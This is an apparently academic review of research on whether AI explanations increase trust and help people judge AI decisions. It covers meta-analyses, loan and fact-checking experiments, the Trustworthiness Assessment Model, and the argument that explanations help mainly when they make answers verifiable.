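By 2021, the evidence on whether explanations increase trust was mixed. Some experiments had found that they did. In others, telling people what information an AI system would analyse when selecting staff had both good and bad effects on attitudes related to trust, such as how fair the process seemed. Explanations did not make automated scheduling decisions seem more just to healthcare workers. Kizilcec and colleagues found that too much information reduced trust, and Papenmeier and colleagues found that explanations either lowered it or made no difference.

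Kästner and colleagues give three reasons why an explanation may fail to raise trust, with very different implications for the gap in trust between sound and unsound systems. First, the explanation may reveal a real problem, in which case it should lower trust. Second, the person may already trust every system completely. An explanation can't raise their trust in a good system, but it could still lower their trust in a bad one. Third, the person may be unable to understand the explanation or use it to evaluate the system. Only in this third case does the explanation not help them judge the system. Researchers can't distinguish these cases if they record only a single average for trust.

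Kästner and colleagues suggested starting with a meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies, to find out which reasons apply. Atf and Lewis (2025) have since combined 90 studies in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* and found a correlation of about 0.2 between explainability and trust, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.17 to 0.22. At that correlation, differences in explainability account for only about 4% of the variation in trust. The correlation also varied considerably between studies, and if Atf and Lewis's estimate of that variation is right, the true correlation could be close to zero in some settings and almost 0.4 in others.

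The hypothesis is therefore right on average, but the effect is small. The result doesn't show whether explanations help people tell good systems from bad ones, because the correlation could be just as high if explanations raised trust in both equally. In studies that rely on questionnaires, the causation might also be reversed, since people who already trust a system may rate its explanations more favourably.

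### Effects on people's decisions

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined 33 studies from 27 articles in which people made decisions that were either correct or incorrect. The effects in the table are differences in accuracy, measured in standard deviations, a unit based on how much participants' scores vary.

| Comparison | Effect on accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
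|---|---|---|
| AI with explanations against no AI | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| AI with explanations against AI alone | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| AI with explanations against AI alone, studies with a low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
| AI with explanations against AI alone, studies with a high risk of bias | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 |

Most of the benefit came from the AI's answers. If participants' accuracy had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, explanations would have added less than one point, and about half a point in the better studies. A vendor that compared people using its system with explanations to people working without the system could easily credit the explanations with an improvement that came from the answers.

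Choosing a different kind of explanation doesn't seem to help. Feature attributions had an effect of 0.11, examples of similar cases 0.07 and counterfactuals −0.02, and these did not differ significantly. The small average also doesn't appear to result from large gains in some tasks cancelling out large losses in others. After Haag removed five outlying estimates, the rest varied little more than they would by chance.

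The evidence is more positive for transparency, a broader category that includes showing people how an automated aid works. According to *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation*, Sargent and colleagues combined 89 experiments and found that transparency improved error rates, speed, trust and effective reliance, but might increase over-reliance when the model was wrong. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* reports an experiment in which greater transparency helped people use an automated aid more accurately, and also raised their trust when the aid did not display its confidence. Transparency can therefore improve judgement, although the possible rise in over-reliance suggests that some of the benefit comes from people following the system more often, whether or not it is right.

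### How people infer trustworthiness from cues

*How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?* (Schlicker, Baum and colleagues, 2025) proposes the Trustworthiness Assessment Model, which helps to locate where explanations fail. The model builds on psychological theories of how people judge each other's personalities. People cannot directly observe whether a stranger is extraverted, so they infer it from cues such as talkativeness and colourful clothes. Similarly, they cannot directly observe a system's actual trustworthiness, so they form a perceived trustworthiness from cues such as accuracy figures, the look of the interface, a company's logo, a colleague's opinion or an explanation.

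In this model, as for Kästner and colleagues, a system's actual trustworthiness depends on how well its characteristics match a particular person's standards. Suppose two patients, one with light skin and one with dark skin, both require a skin-cancer classifier to be 90% accurate. If it is 95% accurate on light skin and 80% on dark skin, it may be trustworthy for the first patient but not the second. An explanation that gives only the average accuracy would mislead both of them.

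A person's perception is accurate only if the cues meet four conditions. The table applies these conditions to an explanation of one of the hiring system's rankings.

| Condition | What it requires | How the explanation could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | The cue varies with actual trustworthiness | Unfair systems produce explanations that look as innocent as those of fair ones |
| Availability | The person has access to the cue | The employer gives Herbert the ranking without the explanation |
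| Detection | The person notices the cue | Herbert accepts the ranking without reading the explanation |
| Use | The person interprets the cue correctly and gives it the right weight | Herbert reads that the system used postcodes but doesn't realise that they can stand in for race |

Relevance corresponds to the likelihood ratio, so an irrelevant cue has a ratio of 1, however persuasive people find it. Schlicker and colleagues give the example of human-like features, which tend to increase trust even though designers can add them to any system. Similarly, the law students who approved a discriminatory bail model noticed its misleading explanation and drew a sensible conclusion from it, but the explanation was not a relevant cue.

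Comprehensibility mainly affects the last condition. Assessability requires more, because people can judge a system from an explanation only if the explanation is relevant and they can interpret it correctly. Even then, they may not read it or give it enough weight against other cues. Schlicker and colleagues cite evidence that laypeople's views of a system depend more on a few personal experiences than on large-scale tests, and that early errors affect trust more than later ones.

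People can also rely on someone else's assessment of a system. An auditor might study the system's explanations and issue a certificate, which a user relies on instead of reading the explanations himself. This can save him a great deal of work, but the auditor may have had different standards, such as checking whether the system is accurate but not whether it is fair.

The model is conceptual, and Schlicker and colleagues do not test it. It still helps interpret experiments, because a disappointing result may mean that participants never read the explanation, that they misunderstood it, or that it contained nothing they could use.

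### A loan experiment with a good and a bad system

*Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (Sunny, 2025) compared trust in two systems that recommended whether to approve loans. One was about 90% accurate, and the other was about 65% accurate because Sunny had randomized 40% of the outcomes in its training data. Each participant used both systems with one type of explanation and then rated their trust.

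| Type of explanation | Average trust, from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|
| None | 2.98 |
| Importance of each feature | 3.51 |
| Detailed explanation in context | 3.87 |
| Interactive, so participants could ask questions | 4.22 |

These averages combine the good and the bad system, so they don't show the gap in trust between the two. If each average gives the systems equal weight, trust in the bad system with interactive explanations was at least 2 × 4.22 − 5 = 3.44, because trust in the good system could not exceed 5. Without explanations, trust in the bad system was at most 2.98, assuming that people did not trust it more than the good one. Participants with interactive explanations therefore trusted the bad system at least 0.46 points more than those without explanations. Trust in the good system may have risen by more or less than that in the bad one, so the gap could have widened or narrowed.

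Sunny's observations fit this inference. Participants accepted the bad system more readily when they could interpret its reasoning or challenge it, and they often equated understandable decisions with fair ones. Novices responded most to the presence of an explanation, while experts' trust was "calibrated" to both systems. Sunny gives no figures for this difference. If it is real, understandable explanations made novices more trusting without helping them assess the systems, and experts could draw on knowledge the explanations did not supply.

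However, the experiment had only 15 participants, so about four people saw each type of explanation. One or two unusually trusting people could have produced much of the difference between groups, and splitting participants further into novices, intermediates and experts leaves very few people in each subgroup. The study is more useful as an example of how to set up the right test than as evidence of the result.

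### Whether people read explanations

Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, found by accident that people may pay little attention to explanations. They analysed data from 283 online participants, who predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out. Each made a first choice, saw an AI's suggestion, and then made a final choice. Most also saw an explanation, given as highlighted data, a bar chart or text.

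To identify careless participants, the researchers hid an instruction inside one explanation, telling readers to choose the wrong answer. Of those who had passed an ordinary attention test, 87% missed it. Participants spent less than five seconds on the explanation in 44.8% of cases.

Participants' accuracy rose from 65.5% on their first choice to 72.3% on their final one, so they were not simply careless. Those who decided within two seconds did no worse than those who took longer. But the AI was right 73% of the time, so participants would have done about as well by copying every suggestion. The improvement is therefore not evidence that explanations helped them find the AI's mistakes.

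Spillner and colleagues acknowledge that the hidden instruction exaggerates the problem. It appeared in the easiest task, after everyone who saw it had already chosen the correct answer and the AI had agreed. People have little reason to read an explanation of something they already believe. Across all tasks, when the AI agreed with them, participants spent about 46% less time on the final choice and hardly ever changed their minds.

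This seriously limits human oversight. If Herbert and the hiring system share a prejudice against April, he will probably agree with her ranking and skip the explanation that might have revealed the prejudice. Tests of comprehensibility usually ask people to read an explanation and then answer questions about it, so they measure what people can understand when they pay attention and may greatly overstate what people notice at work.

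Closer engagement doesn't necessarily help either. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) tested conversational explanations. Better understanding, greater trust and a higher opinion of the explanations partly explained why participants relied on the AI too much. Those who trusted it more were more likely to switch to its advice, but less likely to keep their own correct answer when the AI was wrong. Participants who scored better on an objective test of which features mattered performed better with the AI. This suggests comprehensibility can be valuable when researchers measure what people know rather than how well they feel they understand.

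### Explanations and evidence in fact-checking

In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) measured the reliance gap directly. They gave 208 online participants eight factual claims, each with an AI's verdict and the AI's certainty as a percentage. Half of the verdicts were wrong. Participants could open the two documents the AI had based each verdict on before deciding whether to use the verdict or do more research.

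One claim was that a windmill could never generate as much energy as it took to build. The AI judged this false, with 31% certainty. One group of participants read reasons for the verdict, including that the claim distorted a quotation about badly placed windmills. A second group read reasons for the AI's level of certainty, such as passages in the documents that agreed or conflicted with the claim. The control group read only a sentence repeating the verdict and percentage.

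| Text that participants read | Used the verdict when it was right | Used the verdict when it was wrong | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons for the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 36.6 |
| Reasons for the level of certainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 39.3 |
| Verdict and certainty repeated | 72.8% | 35.5% | 37.3 |

The gap was substantial in every group, so participants could often tell right verdicts from wrong ones. But neither kind of explanation widened the gap by more than chance could explain. Warren and colleagues designed the study to detect medium-sized effects, and each participant saw only four wrong verdicts, so the researchers could have missed a small improvement.

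Participants in every group said they relied on the documents more than on the AI's verdict or its certainty. Of those who received only the repeated verdict, 83% opened all the documents, compared with 55% and 57% in the other groups. Explanations may therefore have saved people some reading without making their judgements noticeably better or worse. Warren and colleagues conclude that access to evidence helps people evaluate an AI's output, but their experiment cannot establish how much it helps, because every group had that access.

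The repeated verdict was an empty explanation, since it contained nothing that participants couldn't already see on the screen. They still rated its usefulness at an average of 4.70 out of 7, compared with 5.12 for reasons for the verdict and 4.98 for reasons for the certainty, and said they had used it in 34% of their decisions. Similarly, the random heatmaps in the hotel review experiment improved people's accuracy almost as much as real ones did.

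All three groups rated the explanations as more useful when the verdict was right. The difference was largest for the empty text, at 0.92 points, compared with 0.71 and 0.60 for the real explanations. Since the empty text was equally uninformative about right and wrong verdicts, participants were probably rating whether they agreed with the verdict after reading the documents, rather than the quality of the explanation. Ratings of usefulness are therefore poor evidence of assessability.

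*Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier findings that people given long written explanations tend to believe plausible ones without closely checking their accuracy or logic. Warren and colleagues did not find this over-reliance, perhaps because their participants could easily open the documents. In their study, 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim. In earlier studies that put the evidence behind links to other websites, only 10 to 28% of people clicked the links.

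### Verification as the condition of useful explanations

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the AI's answer, and that describing the AI's reasoning understandably isn't enough. Fok and Weld also argue that most tasks don't allow easy verification, whatever the explanation, which would account for the many disappointing results.

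An explanation helps when it makes a system's answer easy to check. Finding a route through a maze may take several minutes, but once the system has drawn one, anyone can trace it in seconds and see whether it leads to the exit. A heatmap can show a doctor which part of a photograph of a mole influenced a classifier, but the doctor still has to decide whether the mole is cancerous. The heatmap might expose an obvious mistake, such as a result based on the background, but one that highlights the mole doesn't confirm the diagnosis.

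On this view, explanations are most valuable where an answer is hard to find but easy to check, as with formal proofs. When checking an answer takes as much work as finding it, people gain little from the AI. Warren and colleagues met this problem when they tried out their experiment. They first asked participants whether each claim was true, and several read the documents and ignored the AI, since they could answer without it. Participants paid more attention to the AI only after the researchers changed the question and added a time limit.

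An explanation can help people check an answer even if it doesn't describe how the AI reached it, as with the well-founded arguments that Peter Clark counts as explanations. But when people want to judge how a system makes decisions, the explanation has to describe the system accurately. If a heatmap indicates that a classifier relies on the background of an image, a doctor can learn something about future cases from it only if the classifier does rely on the background.

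People can sometimes learn to use explanations that don't let them verify an answer immediately. Suppose a dermatologist gets biopsy results for every mole and notices that heatmaps highlight the edge of the photograph in 40% of the classifier's wrong results but only 5% of its right ones. Such a heatmap has a likelihood ratio of 8 in favour of the result being wrong. She could learn this only because the biopsies later showed which results were right.

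Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, found some evidence that explanations help more when people also learn the correct answers. They re-analysed 74 studies that compared people working with AI against the better of the two working alone. When participants received explanations but never learned the correct answers, the combination did 0.31 standard deviations worse. When they received both, it did 0.30 better, although the interval ran from −0.18 to 0.48. Learning the correct answers made no clear difference when participants received no explanations.

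The negative finding doesn't mean that explanations made people's decisions worse, because the comparison was not with the same AI without explanations. The positive finding rests on only 24 of 370 results. Participants were given the correct answers in just 10 of the 74 studies, and no study varied this experimentally, so other differences between studies may explain the finding. Still, the typical study had a single session of about 30 tasks, and participants had no practice and weren't given the correct answers. They had little chance to learn which explanations accompany mistakes, so such studies may underestimate what experienced users could do.

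Herbert has few such chances in his job because he never finds out how rejected applicants would have performed. But he can check parts of an explanation. If the explanation is that she ranked last because she has only two years of experience, he can check her CV and then look for applicants with less experience who ranked higher. If he finds one whose application is no stronger in any other respect, the explanation must be false or incomplete. Herbert can make this comparison because he has everyone's applications, but the explanation must give a reason specific enough to check against them.
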